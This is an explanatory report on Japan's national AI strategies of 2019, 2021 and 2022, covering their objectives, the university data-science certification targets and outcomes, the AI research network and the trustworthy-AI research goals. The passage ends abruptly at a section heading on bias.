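# Japan's AI Strategy 2019 and its 2021 and 2022 revisions

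## What did the three strategies decide, and who adopted them?

AI Strategy 2019 is Japan's national strategy for artificial intelligence. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council ("the Council"), a body of cabinet ministers, adopted it on 11 June 2019. The Council revised it as AI Strategy 2021 on 11 June 2021 and as AI Strategy 2022 on 22 April 2022. In these documents, the government decided how Japan would teach its people about AI, organise its AI research and bring AI into hospitals, farms, transport and public offices.

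All three strategies are based on Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that joins digital and physical space to serve people's needs, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The 2019 strategy followed earlier AI policies. In March 2017 an earlier government body, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, drew up a technology strategy and a roadmap for industry around four fields: productivity, health and care, mobility, and information security. An action plan with deadlines followed in August 2018.

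Less than a year later the government started again. The Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) explains why in its introduction. It was "hard to argue that Japan possesses adequate competitiveness" in AI, and Japan had fallen behind while American and Chinese companies fought for supremacy. The introduction adds that some people were more hopeful and thought the contest over data from the field had only just begun, because AI had so many possible uses. Much of the strategy is based on that view.

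In March 2019 the Council had already adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion (people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being), and sustainability. Under these values, the document lists seven working principles, including privacy and security. In the 2019 strategy the ministers promised to respect the three values, and they repeated the promise in 2021.

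### The ministers and the experts

The Council brings most of the cabinet together under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates the government's business for the Prime Minister. (That role has since moved up a level. Slides from the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) on the AI Act of that year describe an AI Strategic Headquarters with the Prime Minister in the chair.)

Judging from the minutes, the ministers decided little in the meetings themselves. On 11 June 2019 they met for sixteen minutes, from 8:21 to 8:37 in the morning, according to the Council's *第５回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2019). The science minister, Takuya Hirai, presented the AI strategy together with a biotechnology strategy and the draft of that year's general innovation strategy, and nine colleagues spoke briefly. Hirai then asked whether they could adopt the texts as drafted, and nobody objected. The meetings of 2021 and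 2022 took twenty minutes each and ended the same way, according to the Council's *第１０回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2021) and *第１１回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2022).

Toshimitsu Motegi, the minister for economic revitalisation, came closest to objecting when he questioned the title of the Social Principles. He thought the Japanese for "human-centric" was slightly off and preferred a phrase meaning roughly that people are the main actors. The Council had approved the text earlier in the same meeting, and the title stayed.

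An expert meeting of three people, Yuichiro Anzai (its chair), Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Atsushi Shinjo of Keio University, drafted the proposal for the 2019 strategy. Anzai presented it to the ministers on 29 March 2019 and told them, according to the Council's *第４回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2019), that it was not a patchwork of the ministries' own measures. The proposal contained four objectives, five fields of application and a research network around three AI centres. Yoshihide Suga, then Chief Cabinet Secretary, asked for a government version by the summer, and the strategy adopted in June kept all of these elements. The experts stayed on to review progress, starting with a follow-up in June 2020.

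The ministries were responsible for carrying out the strategy, which is divided into initiatives, each a single action with a deadline and a responsible ministry. For instance, the Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021) assigns the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry to revise the questions of the IT Passport, an examination in basic computing, in fiscal 2021. Some initiatives are assigned to five bodies, which must have made it hard to know who would answer for a missed deadline.

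| | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 11 June 2019, with Yoshihide Suga in the chair | 11 June 2021, with Katsunobu Kato in the chair | 22 April 2022, with Hirokazu Matsuno in the chair |
| Kind of document | New strategy | Follow-up to the 2019 text | New strategy in four parts |
| Objectives | 1 people, 2 industry, 3 technology systems, 4 international networks | The same four, plus Objective 0 on pandemics and disasters | The same five, with concrete goals under Objective 0 |
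| Fields of application | Five | Six, with manufacturing | Seven, with national security |

### The 2019 strategy

The ministers defined AI broadly as any "system that realizes an intelligent function". Although most recent AI is based on machine learning, they did not want to tie the term to one technique. The wording remained in the later texts.

Under Objective 1, Japan should have the world's best-prepared workforce for the age of AI, relative to its population, and should attract talent from abroad. The ministers had in mind both frontier researchers and people who get AI working in small businesses, and they wanted ordinary citizens to be able to use AI without anxiety. The education targets, which include an introductory course for every university student, serve this objective.

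Objective 2, the economic one, was for Japan to lead the world in applying AI to "real-world industry". The ministers used this term for medicine, agriculture, materials, logistics, manufacturing equipment and anything else that creates value only through contact with people, nature or hardware. These industries hold a great deal of information that nobody has yet collected systematically, so Japan did not have to catch up with an established leader, unlike in search engines or social networks. The ministers called online shopping and social networks "a subject for future study". The 2021 strategy and the Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), the draft of the third strategy, repeat that sentence.

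The ministers suggested labour productivity as a measure for Objective 2. An hour's work in Japan produced $47.5 in 2017, against $72.0 in the United States and $69.8 in Germany. To catch up within about ten years, Japan would have to raise nominal productivity by more than 6 per cent a year. That is a very high rate for a mature economy, and the ministers conceded that it would take a very bold change in the structure of industry. The 2022 draft no longer included the 6 per cent figure, although in the newer figures Japan was still at about two thirds of the American level.

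Objective 3 is less specific and came with no measure of progress. Japan was to develop a set of technologies for a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity", along with the institutions to run them, so that women, foreigners and old people could take a full part in social life. Under Objective 4, Japan would take the lead in building international networks for AI research and education, with partners in Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa as well as in Europe and North America.

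After the objectives come the initiatives. One part of the document covers education and research. Another covers the application of AI, data infrastructure, digital government, and support for small firms and start-ups. Ethics gets about one page out of sixty. For application the ministers chose five priority areas:

- health, medical care and long-term care
- agriculture
- national resilience, meaning infrastructure and disaster prevention
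- transport infrastructure and logistics
- regional revitalisation through smart cities

All of these belong to the physical world, and they match the problems the ministers listed at the start: an ageing, shrinking population and decaying infrastructure.

### The 2021 revision

AI Strategy 2021 mostly updates the 2019 strategy. The ministers subtitled it as a follow-up, reprinted the 2019 introduction and kept the chapters in the same order. They added manufacturing to the fields of application and gave the certification system for university programmes its own section. They labelled each initiative as continued, updated or new. The ministers reported that most work was on schedule but admitted that people could not yet properly feel its effects in skills, industry or research.

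The main addition is Objective 0, which says Japan should build the organisation and technology to protect lives and property as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters. COVID-19 had exposed what the ministers called an unbelievable delay in digitalisation in both government and business. Officials still passed information on paper, and often nobody knew who owned which data. The ministers wrote that these problems came before any AI strategy. They expected more pandemics, as well as a great earthquake under Tokyo or along the Nankai Trough off the Pacific coast.

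For the first year, though, Objective 0 had no programmes of its own. Ministries were to do what they could with existing programmes, and the government would consider new ones from fiscal 2022. The Council treated the whole text as a stopgap. At the meeting that approved it, Kato told the science minister to produce a new strategy by about the end of the year, citing the fast-moving situation abroad in security and ethics.

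### The 2022 strategy

The new strategy took about four months longer than that. In September 2021 the expert meeting approved a separate panel to prepare it, according to the Cabinet Office's *第８回 イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「ＡＩ戦略」（AI 戦略実行会議）議事要旨* (2021). Ichikawa (2025) gives the panel's English name as the New AI Strategy Study Council. Kitano chaired it. At the first of its five meetings, on 26 October 2021, the other members were a data strategist from Keio University and Yahoo Japan, a futurist, the head of a national cybersecurity institute and a former bank executive, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和 3 年度 第 1 回 新ＡＩ戦略検討会議 議事要旨* (2021). Officials from nine ministries and agencies also attended. The panel considered a draft of the strategy at its fifth meeting.

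Developments abroad were part of the case for starting afresh. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), the official overview of the adopted text, lists the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to regulate AI, China's plan to build AI into its armed forces, and an American plan to raise non-military AI spending to $32 billion a year by 2026.

The text has four parts: basic matters, imminent crises, the deployment of AI in society, and a final part that continues the work on education, research, data and ethics. The adopted version keeps the draft's objectives, goals and advice to readers. The version that went to the ministers also includes a line about seeking synergy with the national strategies for quantum technology and biotechnology, which does not appear in the Cabinet Office's overview of the draft, *ＡＩ戦略2022（案）の概要* (2022).

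The panel now set concrete goals under Objective 0. For national resilience, it said Japan should build digital twins, computer models that mirror a real place and change as it changes. In the draft, the panel said that during an earthquake or flood such a model would have to link forecasts of weather and ground movement to likely landslides and burst riverbanks. It would also have to connect these to where people are, where rescuers can get through, which power and water lines have failed, and which shelters lack food. Officials could then anticipate the next problem and test a response before ordering it. This requires real-time data from many organisations, and power and communications that survive the disaster, so the panel made thorough digitalisation a precondition.

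To strengthen national resilience, the panel also wanted to connect Japanese data platforms with those of other countries, including India, so that companies could reach larger markets and keep working if disaster struck at home. The second strand, planetary resilience, means using AI on problems such as unstable food supply, balancing renewable energy and biodiversity loss. The third is "resilient and responsible AI", meaning systems that people can trust and attackers cannot easily break.

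The panel opened the part on deployment with the criticism that, while other countries were changing fast with AI, many Japanese either failed to notice or told themselves that Japan would surely catch up. It asked readers to give up three beliefs.

The panel wanted people to think of AI as something that works alongside human workers, not just as a replacement for them. It accepted that AI should sometimes replace workers, where the machine is more accurate than people or where a few mistakes do not matter. But much everyday work calls for judgement over a wide range of information or, like surgery, tolerates almost no error. A company that counts only full replacement as using AI will therefore find few places to use it.

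Many managers also suppose that only engineers can understand AI, so they wait until they can hire some. They could instead study other companies' cases to learn what AI products do and how well, buy an existing system and compete on something else. The panel agreed that data matters, but not that it is everything, and thought it a mistake to wait for a huge amount of it. A company can launch a service that gathers data as customers use it, then use that data to improve the AI and attract more use. Elsewhere in the draft, the panel cites a 2021 book on this cycle co-written by one of its members, Kazuhiro Obara.

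All this is plausible, but the panel offered no survey of Japanese managers' beliefs and no figures on adoption to support its judgement that mistaken beliefs hold AI back as much as cost or a lack of staff. Its own deployment goals treat the shortage of staff and the rules on data as separate obstacles.

The panel centred these five goals on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) because of its uses in image recognition and language processing. The first goal is more reliable AI because, according to one view the Cabinet Office reports, Japanese users expect excessively high quality and hesitate over anything less. The second is better data, because individual sectors hold plenty but use it less than their foreign counterparts do. The measures for this second goal include a single line assigning the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications to collect and build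 Japanese datasets and large language models.

The third goal covers people and rules. The panel wanted more exchange of researchers with other countries, national laboratories to give companies more technical information, and research assistants' pay to reflect what industry offers. The fourth goal is for the government to use AI itself. Most ministries had not yet started, and the panel suggested they begin with ordinary products already on the market.

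The fifth goal is to combine AI with fields where Japan is already strong, such as materials science, drug discovery, machinery, food, tourism and animation. Under this goal, AI Strategy 2022 lists the problems particular to Japan that AI should help with. The list repeats the five fields from 2019 and manufacturing from 2021, and adds national security. Nobuo Kishi, the defence minister, said at the Council's meeting that the term had never appeared in an AI strategy before. His ministry's entry in the overview is research on applying AI to the defence of Japan.

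## How was every university student to learn about AI, and how many do?

For Objective 1, the one about people, the Council set yearly targets to reach by 2025. Each year Japan was to teach mathematics, data science and AI to:

- about 1 million high school graduates, meaning all of them
- about 500,000 university and technical college students, again all of them, at the introductory "literacy level"
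- about 250,000 students at the "applied basic level", where they use data science and AI in their own field of study
- about 2,000 experts, about 100 of them "top class"
- about 1 million working adults

The ministers compared these skills with reading, writing and the abacus, the old basics of Japanese schooling. They also wanted about 1 million people a year who could use AI to solve regional problems, but did not say whether these were the same adults.

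### Where the numbers came from

The Council explained most of the figures in footnotes. For adults, it started from a workforce of about 60 million and chose, without giving a reason, to reach a quarter of it, 15 million people, over ten years. In that time, universities and technical colleges would produce about 5 million graduates who had taken a course. That left 10 million adults to reach, or 1 million a year.

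The target of 250,000 students combines two groups. The Council counted all of the roughly 160,000 a year who study science, engineering, agriculture, medicine or dentistry, and about 30 per cent (110,000) of the roughly 370,000 who study the humanities and social sciences. These add up to 270,000, slightly more than the target.

The Council based the figure of 2,000 experts a year on the number of Japanese companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, about 6,000. At that rate, each of these companies could hire a new expert every three years. The Council similarly based the figure of 100 top-class people on a count of about 500 industries.

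These figures are round shares of head counts, with no estimate of how many such people employers would hire. An official estimate came in January 2026, when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry projected that by 2040 Japan would have 3.39 million too few people who can work with AI and robots, and 4.37 million too many office workers. The education ministry cited these projections in its April 2026 briefing for universities as a reason to teach the subject.

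### The model curriculum

The Council relied on a model curriculum, shared teaching materials, subsidies and a government seal of approval. A consortium of universities led by the University of Tokyo wrote the curriculum, publishing the literacy level in April 2020 and the applied basic level in March 2021.

The consortium now has about 400 member institutions in nine regional groups. It offers textbooks, lecture videos, real data sets and sample syllabuses, and has made online classes with the Open University of Japan. These should be useful to small colleges with no data scientist on staff. The government funds the consortium through its grants to national universities. The Council also planned to favour universities that taught the subject when it gave out grants and private school subsidies.

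The literacy level has three core parts. In the first, students learn how data and AI are changing society, what kinds of data exist and how hospitals, factories, banks and others use them. In the second, they practise reading, explaining and handling data using real examples. The third covers what to be careful about, including personal data, data ethics and the government's principles for AI in society.

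Programming is optional at the literacy level, so a student can finish it without writing any code. Algorithms, image recognition, and further statistics and mathematics are also optional. One private university, Teikyo Heisei, taught generative AI and information security and gave students data exercises in Excel, according to its *数理・データサイエンス・AIリテラシー教育プログラム 2025年度 自己点検・評価報告書* (2026).

The applied basic level is much more technical. It covers statistics, linear algebra, calculus, algorithms and programming, then machine learning and deep learning. Students also have to do practical exercises or a project on a real problem.

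In February 2024 the consortium revised both levels to cover generative AI. At the literacy level it added terms such as large language models and prompt engineering, and suggested how to run a class. Students would first learn roughly how the systems work and look at good and bad uses, including deepfakes. They would then try a system, see it make mistakes and discuss the risks in groups.

The education ministry recommends all this but left its requirements for literacy-level programmes unchanged, so a university can probably meet them while teaching very little of what it recommends. The ministry made generative AI a required topic at the applied basic level. It began certifying programmes under the revised curriculum in fiscal 2025.

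### The certification system

The education minister certifies good programmes at universities, junior colleges and technical colleges. A university must start its programme before applying for certification. The programme must carry credits towards graduation and follow the model curriculum. At the literacy level, it must be open to students of every faculty, and students from several faculties, including the humanities and social sciences, must already have taken it. At the applied basic level, a single faculty can also apply with a programme for its own students.

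The university has to tell students on its website which courses they need and what they will learn. It also has to encourage them to enrol, evaluate the programme, seek outside views and publish the results. In spring it sends the ministry its syllabuses, its enrolment record and its plan for raising enrolment. Officials check the papers, and a panel of outside experts (six in 2026, from universities, companies and a public agency) reviews them. The ministry announces the results in late August. A first certification lasts five years and a renewal lasts three. A certified university may print the official logo on its certificates and advertising.

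Certification does not seem hard to get or renew. In 2022 the education ministry certified every programme that applied, according to the Obunsha Educational Information Center's *2022年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2022). The first 78 certifications expired in March 2026, and on 1 April the ministry listed 77 literacy-level programmes with a new three-year term.

The ministry gave the best programmes a higher grade, "Plus". To earn it at the literacy level, a university needed measures to get at least half of all its students to enrol, as well as some ideas of its own (Kashima, 2022, *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度（MDASH）による新たな価値創出*). In 2021 the ministry gave this grade to 11 of the 78 programmes. It stopped awarding the literacy-level "Plus" in 2026, after 33 programmes had received it.

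The applied basic "Plus" award continues, and its new criteria give more weight to what graduates and employers think of the programme. The ministry tells applicants that advanced content or a large number of courses will not win the award, because it wants ideas that other universities can copy. One of the two winners in 2026, a school at Kumamoto University, has a compulsory course in which students work with results from a professional football league.

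### Schools and Information I

For high schools, the main measure is Information I, a subject on computing, data and the information society. It became compulsory in fiscal 2022, so the first pupils to start under the new rule would finish in March 2025, in time for the target. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2019【概要】* (2019) also lists a drastic increase in the number of universities that use Information I in their entrance exams. The Council planned to look into adding the subject to the common university entrance exam from fiscal 2024, possibly on computers, and to steer subsidies to private universities that adopted it. The ministers presumably cared about this because pupils take a subject more seriously when it counts for university entrance.

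The Council also wanted a computer for every pupil. In March 2020 there was one for every 4.9 pupils. According to the education ministry's April 2024 progress report, every pupil had one by the end of fiscal 2023, and about nine schools in ten used them in class at least three times a week. The ministry also set aside 10 billion yen to equip about 1,000 high schools that emphasise information and mathematics.

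The 1 million graduates may not all have learned the basics, even with a compulsory subject and a computer. Yasumoto and colleagues, who train teachers in Hyogo Prefecture, point out that the government expects every pupil to reach the literacy level, but nobody had drawn up a systematic model curriculum for schools like the one the consortium made for universities. They set out to make their own table linking school lessons to the university material.

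Information I already covers data security, personal information, copyright and ways of presenting data, all of which come up again at the literacy level. The consortium advises universities to review this material or go deeper, depending on what students already understand.

### Places and students

The education ministry certified its first 78 programmes in 2021, according to the Obunsha Educational Information Center's *2025年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2025). In the table below, the 2022 totals come from the ministry's *AI戦略2019と数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度について* (2023), and the 2023 totals come from the Obunsha center's *2023年度 数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定校公表* (2023). The rest come from the ministry's summaries for August of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

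| August | Literacy-level programmes | Places a year | Applied basic programmes | Places a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 217 | – | 68 | – |
| 2023 | 382 | – | 147 | – |
| 2024 | 494 | about 500,000 | 243 | about 190,000 |
| 2025 | 592 | about 550,000 | 366 | about 250,000 |
| 2026 | 655 | about 610,000 | 421 | about 290,000 |
| Target for fiscal 2025 | – | 500,000 | – | 250,000 |

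Japan met both targets on time, measured by the number of student places. The education ministry announced this in a March 2026 paper and said it would now concentrate on quality.

But a place only means that a student in one year group could take the programme. If a university opens its programme to everybody, its whole intake presumably counts, even if few sign up. The Council's target was for all students to acquire the skills. The education ministry repeats that target in its detailed rules for literacy-level certification, but gives the scheme the more modest purpose of expanding opportunities to learn.

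The ministry asks certified institutions every year how many students enrolled and how many finished. Its summaries for 2025 and 2026 give no national total for either, so they cannot show how close Japan came to teaching 500,000 students at the literacy level or 250,000 at the applied basic level.

A university can have far more places on a programme than students who complete it. The University of Fukui had 3,435 students eligible for its literacy-level programme in fiscal 2024, and 408 of them completed it that year, according to its *2024年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (2025). The 3,435 probably cover about four year groups, so the 408 would be nearly half of one year's intake. In the engineering faculty, 2,373 students were eligible for the applied basic programme, and none had yet completed it.

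Hokkaido Musashi Women's University made its four courses compulsory, and all 82 students took and passed every one, according to its *2024年度 データサイエンス・ＡＩリテラシー教育プログラム 自己点検評価報告書* (2025). The number of places in a programme is a good guide to the number of students only if the programme is compulsory. Since a plan to enrol half the students once helped a university earn a "Plus", many programmes probably started with well under half their university's students enrolled.

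About 630,000 people now enter university each year, so the target of 500,000 never quite covered "all" students. Even the 610,000 places in 2026, which include those at junior and technical colleges, are too few for everyone.

The students without a place are mostly at private universities, public universities (run by prefectures and cities) and junior colleges. By February 2026 the ministry had certified literacy-level programmes at 98 per cent of technical colleges and 94 per cent of national universities, but at only 60 per cent of private universities, 45 per cent of public ones and 22 per cent of junior colleges. At the applied basic level, 78 per cent of national universities had a certified programme, compared with 20 per cent of private ones. All 46 literacy-level programmes newly certified in August 2026 belong to public or private institutions, nine of them junior colleges.

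In July 2021, Tokyo Medical and Dental University surveyed all 110 medical and dental schools in Japan about their teaching of mathematics, data science and AI, and 51 replied (*「医学・歯学分野における数理・データサイエンス・AI教育の開発」事業にかかる2021年度数理・DS・AI教育実施状況アンケート集計結果*). They reported 24,355 enrolments in 237 literacy-level courses and 14,656 in 141 applied basic courses. A student who took three courses counts three times in these figures. Schools that taught the subject may also have been more willing to reply.

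### Experts and working adults

One of the programmes for experts is a double major in which graduate students, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, add data science or computer science to their own field. The education ministry started it in fiscal 2022 and gave it 410 million yen for fiscal 2026. One measure of its success is the number of degree programmes universities have set up, which does not measure how many of the 2,000 experts a year Japan is producing. The ministry chose the scheme for a public spending review in 2026 because it thought the goals needed checking. The review's points for discussion include strengthening evaluation and running the scheme according to its results.

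For adults, the government later set a different target, to train 2.3 million "digital" workers between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026. It trained about 330,000 in the first year against a goal of 250,000, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's report of December 2023. This target covers different groups and skills from the Council's target of 1 million adults a year. Even if the government meets the later target in full, it will have trained an average of 460,000 people a year.

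### What students learn

Much of the evidence on learning comes from universities' reviews of their own programmes, and most of it is students' opinions of the teaching. Such surveys are weak evidence of whether students can do anything new. At Josai International University, 85.2 per cent of students in the literacy-level courses agreed in 2025 that the explanations were clear and that they had understood them. Across most of the applied basic courses the figure was 84.1 per cent, but the answers there did not match the grades. The university concluded that understanding a lesson differs from being able to use the skill, and promised more support.

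Mixed ability is another difficulty. Teachers at Maebashi Institute of Technology reported in 2025 that their students' proficiency varied considerably. They planned harder exercises for the more proficient students, and a reviewer suggested that these students could also teach the others. The problem may be worse at universities that put engineering and literature students in the same course.

Of the 46 new literacy-level programmes of 2026, 30 require only one or two credits, and a single course often carries two. One course is unlikely to cover social change, data analysis, ethics and generative AI in any depth. But the literacy level is meant as an introduction for everyone, and a long programme would probably put off the students who most need it.

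That defence does not hold for the applied basic level, where requirements vary widely. Of the programmes certified in 2026, the one at the International University of Health and Welfare requires 2 credits, and the one at Hiroshima City University's information sciences faculty requires 32. Each counts as one programme in the ministry's total.

The education ministry accepts that more needs to be done, especially in the humanities and social sciences, which about half of university students study. It wants teaching equivalent to the applied basic level to spread in those fields. As an example, it outlines a university where students would take basic courses in AI and statistics, then short ones on using generative AI, cybersecurity and data analysis. It is also offering universities, mainly large private ones, up to about 4 billion yen each to expand science and engineering, on condition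 that they cut places in the humanities and social sciences. They can spend some of the money on improving teaching in the faculties that shrink.

Universities need teachers for all of this. An existing fund for expanding science and digital courses had selected 261 projects by fiscal 2025, but universities abandoned some of them early, partly because they could not find enough students or staff. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics, a national research institute, has been working since 2021 to increase the number of teachers. In its first scheme, senior academics trained assistant professors and postdoctoral researchers to teach statistics at universities, and these were then to train graduate students. The institute says the scheme far exceeded its targets. In August 2026 it was preparing to select the first group for a successor scheme, according to its *2026年度 総会 議事次第* (2026).

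## What were the research network and the trustworthy AI goals meant to deliver?

The Council wanted a network to connect Japan's scattered AI laboratories. It also wanted AI systems reliable enough for people to trust, which it called Trusted Quality AI. The network still exists but mainly shares information. The Trusted Quality AI goals were due in March 2026, at the end of fiscal 2025, and only the quality assurance goal has led to an obvious product.

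In 2019 the Council wrote that Japanese AI research had begun to lag noticeably in fundamental areas. Researchers were slow to use big data and computing power, and too few of their results reached practical use. Basic research, general-purpose research and applied research in each sector had developed separately, with little work across the boundaries. The ministers also thought Japan could no longer develop the whole range of AI technology alone, and they wanted laboratories to stop imitating research unrelated to Japan's strengths.

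The government had tried to coordinate this work before. JST, a national agency that funds research, describes an earlier strategy council as a "control tower" for five national research agencies under three ministries. This coordination probably did not work well, given the gloomy 2019 diagnosis.

### The AI core centres

The Council organised research around the AI centres of three national institutes:

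- RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) works on theory and on new basic techniques. It grew out of a project that the education ministry started in fiscal 2016.
- The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) works on language, including translation and speech for foreign visitors and residents. It also builds models of how the brain perceives and thinks.
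- The AI Research Center of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) takes research to industry. AIST reports joint research with more than 40 companies, as well as with the National Cancer Center. It also runs ABCI, a large computing system for AI.

The ministers wanted each centre to lead the world in its own area. The division makes sense in principle, but it also follows the boundaries between ministries, so each ministry kept its own institute and its own branch of AI. RIKEN belongs to the education ministry, NICT to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and AIST to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

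The government set up an AI Steering Committee, under the expert meeting that had drafted the strategy, to bring the centres together. By 2021 the committee had written action plans for recruitment, the research environment and communication. The centres had bought more computing power, moved some paperwork into English and held symposia with foreign institutes. These steps supported research but didn't give the centres a common research agenda. In the 2021 strategy the Council was still asking them to devise joint projects that combined their strengths. It told them to fund these by reviewing existing projects strictly and keeping only those that produced results.

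The individual centres did produce results. RIKEN's researchers proved several theorems about why deep learning works, and NICT made machine translation of short sentences good enough for companies to sell, according to the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021). AIST found a way to generate training images from mathematical formulas. But the Council conceded in 2021 that American and Chinese researchers still wrote a large share of the papers at the top AI conferences, and that Japan had little presence in new fields such as AI.

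### The AI Research and Development Network

The three institutes founded the network in December 2019, according to the education ministry (MEXT, 2024). AIST provides the secretariat. Hiroaki Kitano, a member of the expert meeting, became chair of both the network and the Steering Committee above it. Holding these roles together probably made coordination quicker, but it also meant he was partly reviewing his own work, because the expert meeting reviewed the strategy's progress.

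The ministers wanted AIST's secretariat to coordinate the direction of AI research at every institution in the network. The Cabinet Office repeated this aim in October 2019, when it proposed launching the network by December. It also proposed arranging joint research, exchanging staff and supporting young researchers.

What AIST offered universities two months later was more modest. AIST's *「人工知能研究開発ネットワーク」参加ご案内* (2019), the invitation to join, describes a "loose" alliance of universities and public research institutes. Membership was free and open only to whole organisations, not individual researchers. AIST proposed to give members:

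- publicity for their work on a shared website and social media
- the chance to exhibit at international conferences, sometimes at their own expense
- enquiries from foreign institutes looking for partners
- news of government policies, budgets, projects and computing facilities
- online discussions, including about possible joint projects

The network offers its members no research funding. It can tell them about a grant, but they have to apply to a ministry or an agency such as JST. The benefits listed in its membership leaflet likewise include information about funders' programmes but no money. The network therefore has little power to fix the problem the ministers diagnosed, because a university that pays nothing and receives no money has no strong reason to change its research plans when a secretariat in another institute suggests it.

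The loose arrangement did make the network easy to join. It had 115 member institutions by the end of March 2021. It had 116 that September, according to the Cabinet Office, so most interested institutions may already have joined.

The original plan also included foreign members from fiscal 2020, but AIST opened the network only to Japanese institutions and put off decisions about companies and foreign institutes. In the 2021 strategy, the Council asked for better publicity abroad and more articles in English. It also wanted a stronger secretariat, with closer ties to ministries and funders, so that the network could become the hub of Japanese AI research.

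There is little sign that it did. On a web page with news up to May 2026, NICT describes the network as a source of information on Japanese AI research and a forum for discussing cooperation. AIST offered much the same in 2019. NICT gives no membership figure. The OECD's entry on the network, *AI Japan R&D Network*, also mentions exchanges of opinion among researchers and lists no end date.

### The core research programme

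The Council's two main research priorities were AI for the physical world and AI for inclusion, meaning technology that suits people with very different needs. The Council also promised support for "emergent" research, where scientists choose their own subjects, because many breakthroughs come from fields nobody had picked out. A core programme in four parts supported this work. In an appendix, the ministers listed goals for each part, most with a deadline and a responsible ministry.

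| Part | What it covers | Example of a goal | Deadline (fiscal year) | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theories and technologies | Learning from limited data, language, speech, brain models | Answer questions from a large amount of text | 2030 | Communications |
| Devices and architecture | Chips, memory, quantum computing | Make AI chips at least ten times as energy-efficient | 2022 | Economy |
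| Trusted Quality AI | Privacy, bias, explanation, quality | Evaluate the quality of AI for high-risk uses | 2025 | Economy |
| System components | AI for discovery, for the physical world and for working with people | Build an "AI scientist" that plans and runs experiments on cells | 2030 | Education |

Some of these deadlines were far too cautious. The ministers gave researchers until fiscal 2030 to build systems that could answer questions from large amounts of text, and systems that could help a user brainstorm in conversation. Public chatbots could do both by the end of 2022. The ministers expected language technology to improve in stages, with separate projects for translation, speech and dialogue, and they also planned their work on trust for that kind of AI.

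### Trusted Quality AI

The Council said it wanted trustworthy AI to put the Social Principles into practice and to give Japan a competitive advantage.

These reasons do not always lead to the same research. A factory will pay for a vision system that makes fewer mistakes because mistakes cost it money. It has less reason to pay for a recruitment system that treats applicants fairly, because rejected applicants are not its customers. Market demand may encourage reliability, but fairness to outsiders probably depends more on principle or law.

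The ministers set four goals, all for fiscal 2025:

- Privacy protection: techniques that let organisations share and use personal data while protecting the people it describes. The education ministry was responsible.
- Removal of bias: theories and techniques to eliminate "broad biases" from data, algorithms and the way people operate AI. The education ministry was responsible for this as well.
- Explanation: an understanding of how deep learning works in principle, a way to see the basis of its decisions, and explanations that help people make their own. The education and economy ministries shared this goal.
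- Quality assurance: for high-risk uses, a clear statement of what a system is for, and methods to evaluate how well it works within those limits. The economy ministry was responsible.

None of the four goals had a measure of success. The Cabinet Office's draft of the 2022 strategy kept Trusted Quality AI as a heading but no longer listed the goals or their deadlines, so they can be judged only by their original wording.

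#### Quality assurance

Suppose a company builds a system to find cracks in photographs of bridges. Under this goal, the company would first specify which bridges, cameras and weather conditions the system is for, then test it in those conditions. A good result would not show that the system also works on photographs of tunnels.

In June 2020 AIST published the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline. An early version of a test bed for evaluating the quality of machine learning systems, with limited functions, followed in November. In 2022 the economy ministry was still improving the guideline and building the test bed. A September 2025 list of safety projects by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) includes AIST's work on guidelines and standards.

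The economy ministry broadly met this goal, since it had a published method more than five years before the deadline. It is less clear whether the method has improved AI products. The Cabinet Office's 2021 progress report records the guideline's publication, but not how many companies use it.

#### Explanation

RIKEN's theorems belong to the first part of this goal. Its researchers proved, for example, that training can find the best overall solution and that deep learning can predict well even from data with very many variables. These results help explain why deep learning works, but not why a system flagged a particular patient's scan.

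In 2021 the Council told the three core centres to agree on how to work together on explainable AI and to start within the fiscal year. NEDO, the economy ministry's technology funding agency, had its own programme. Its list of planned participants, *「人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, contains six projects on explainable AI. In one, Kyoto University and the school supplier Uchida Yoko planned a learning system in which students explain their reasoning and the AI explains its advice, so that both improve. In another, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and GE Healthcare Japan planned to build deep learning systems out of modules, to make their workings easier to inspect. A third involved two universities and the mayonnaise maker Kewpie.

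AIST took part in one of the six, and neither RIKEN nor NICT appears among them. The education ministry had separate projects on explainable AI for security and on checking the reliability of AI medical diagnoses. The work was useful but fairly scattered.

The ministries did not meet this goal as it was worded. Researchers now have partial methods for looking inside neural networks, but they still cannot reliably and fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer.

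#### Privacy

The 2022 panel hoped to use federated learning for data spread across several countries, where privacy law might stop the data from crossing borders. With this method, several hospitals, for example, could each train a copy of the same model on their own patients' records. Each hospital sends the changes in its model, but not the records, to a central computer, which combines the changes and sends back an improved model. The process then repeats. The method is not perfectly private, because an attacker can sometimes work out details of the records from the changes.

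By 2022 the communications ministry was funding a federated system to predict risky behaviour from sensor data, and the economy ministry was funding ways to process companies' data while keeping it hidden. So the techniques existed well before March 2026. But the goal was to get more personal data into circulation, and the existence of the techniques is weak evidence that this happened.

#### Bias

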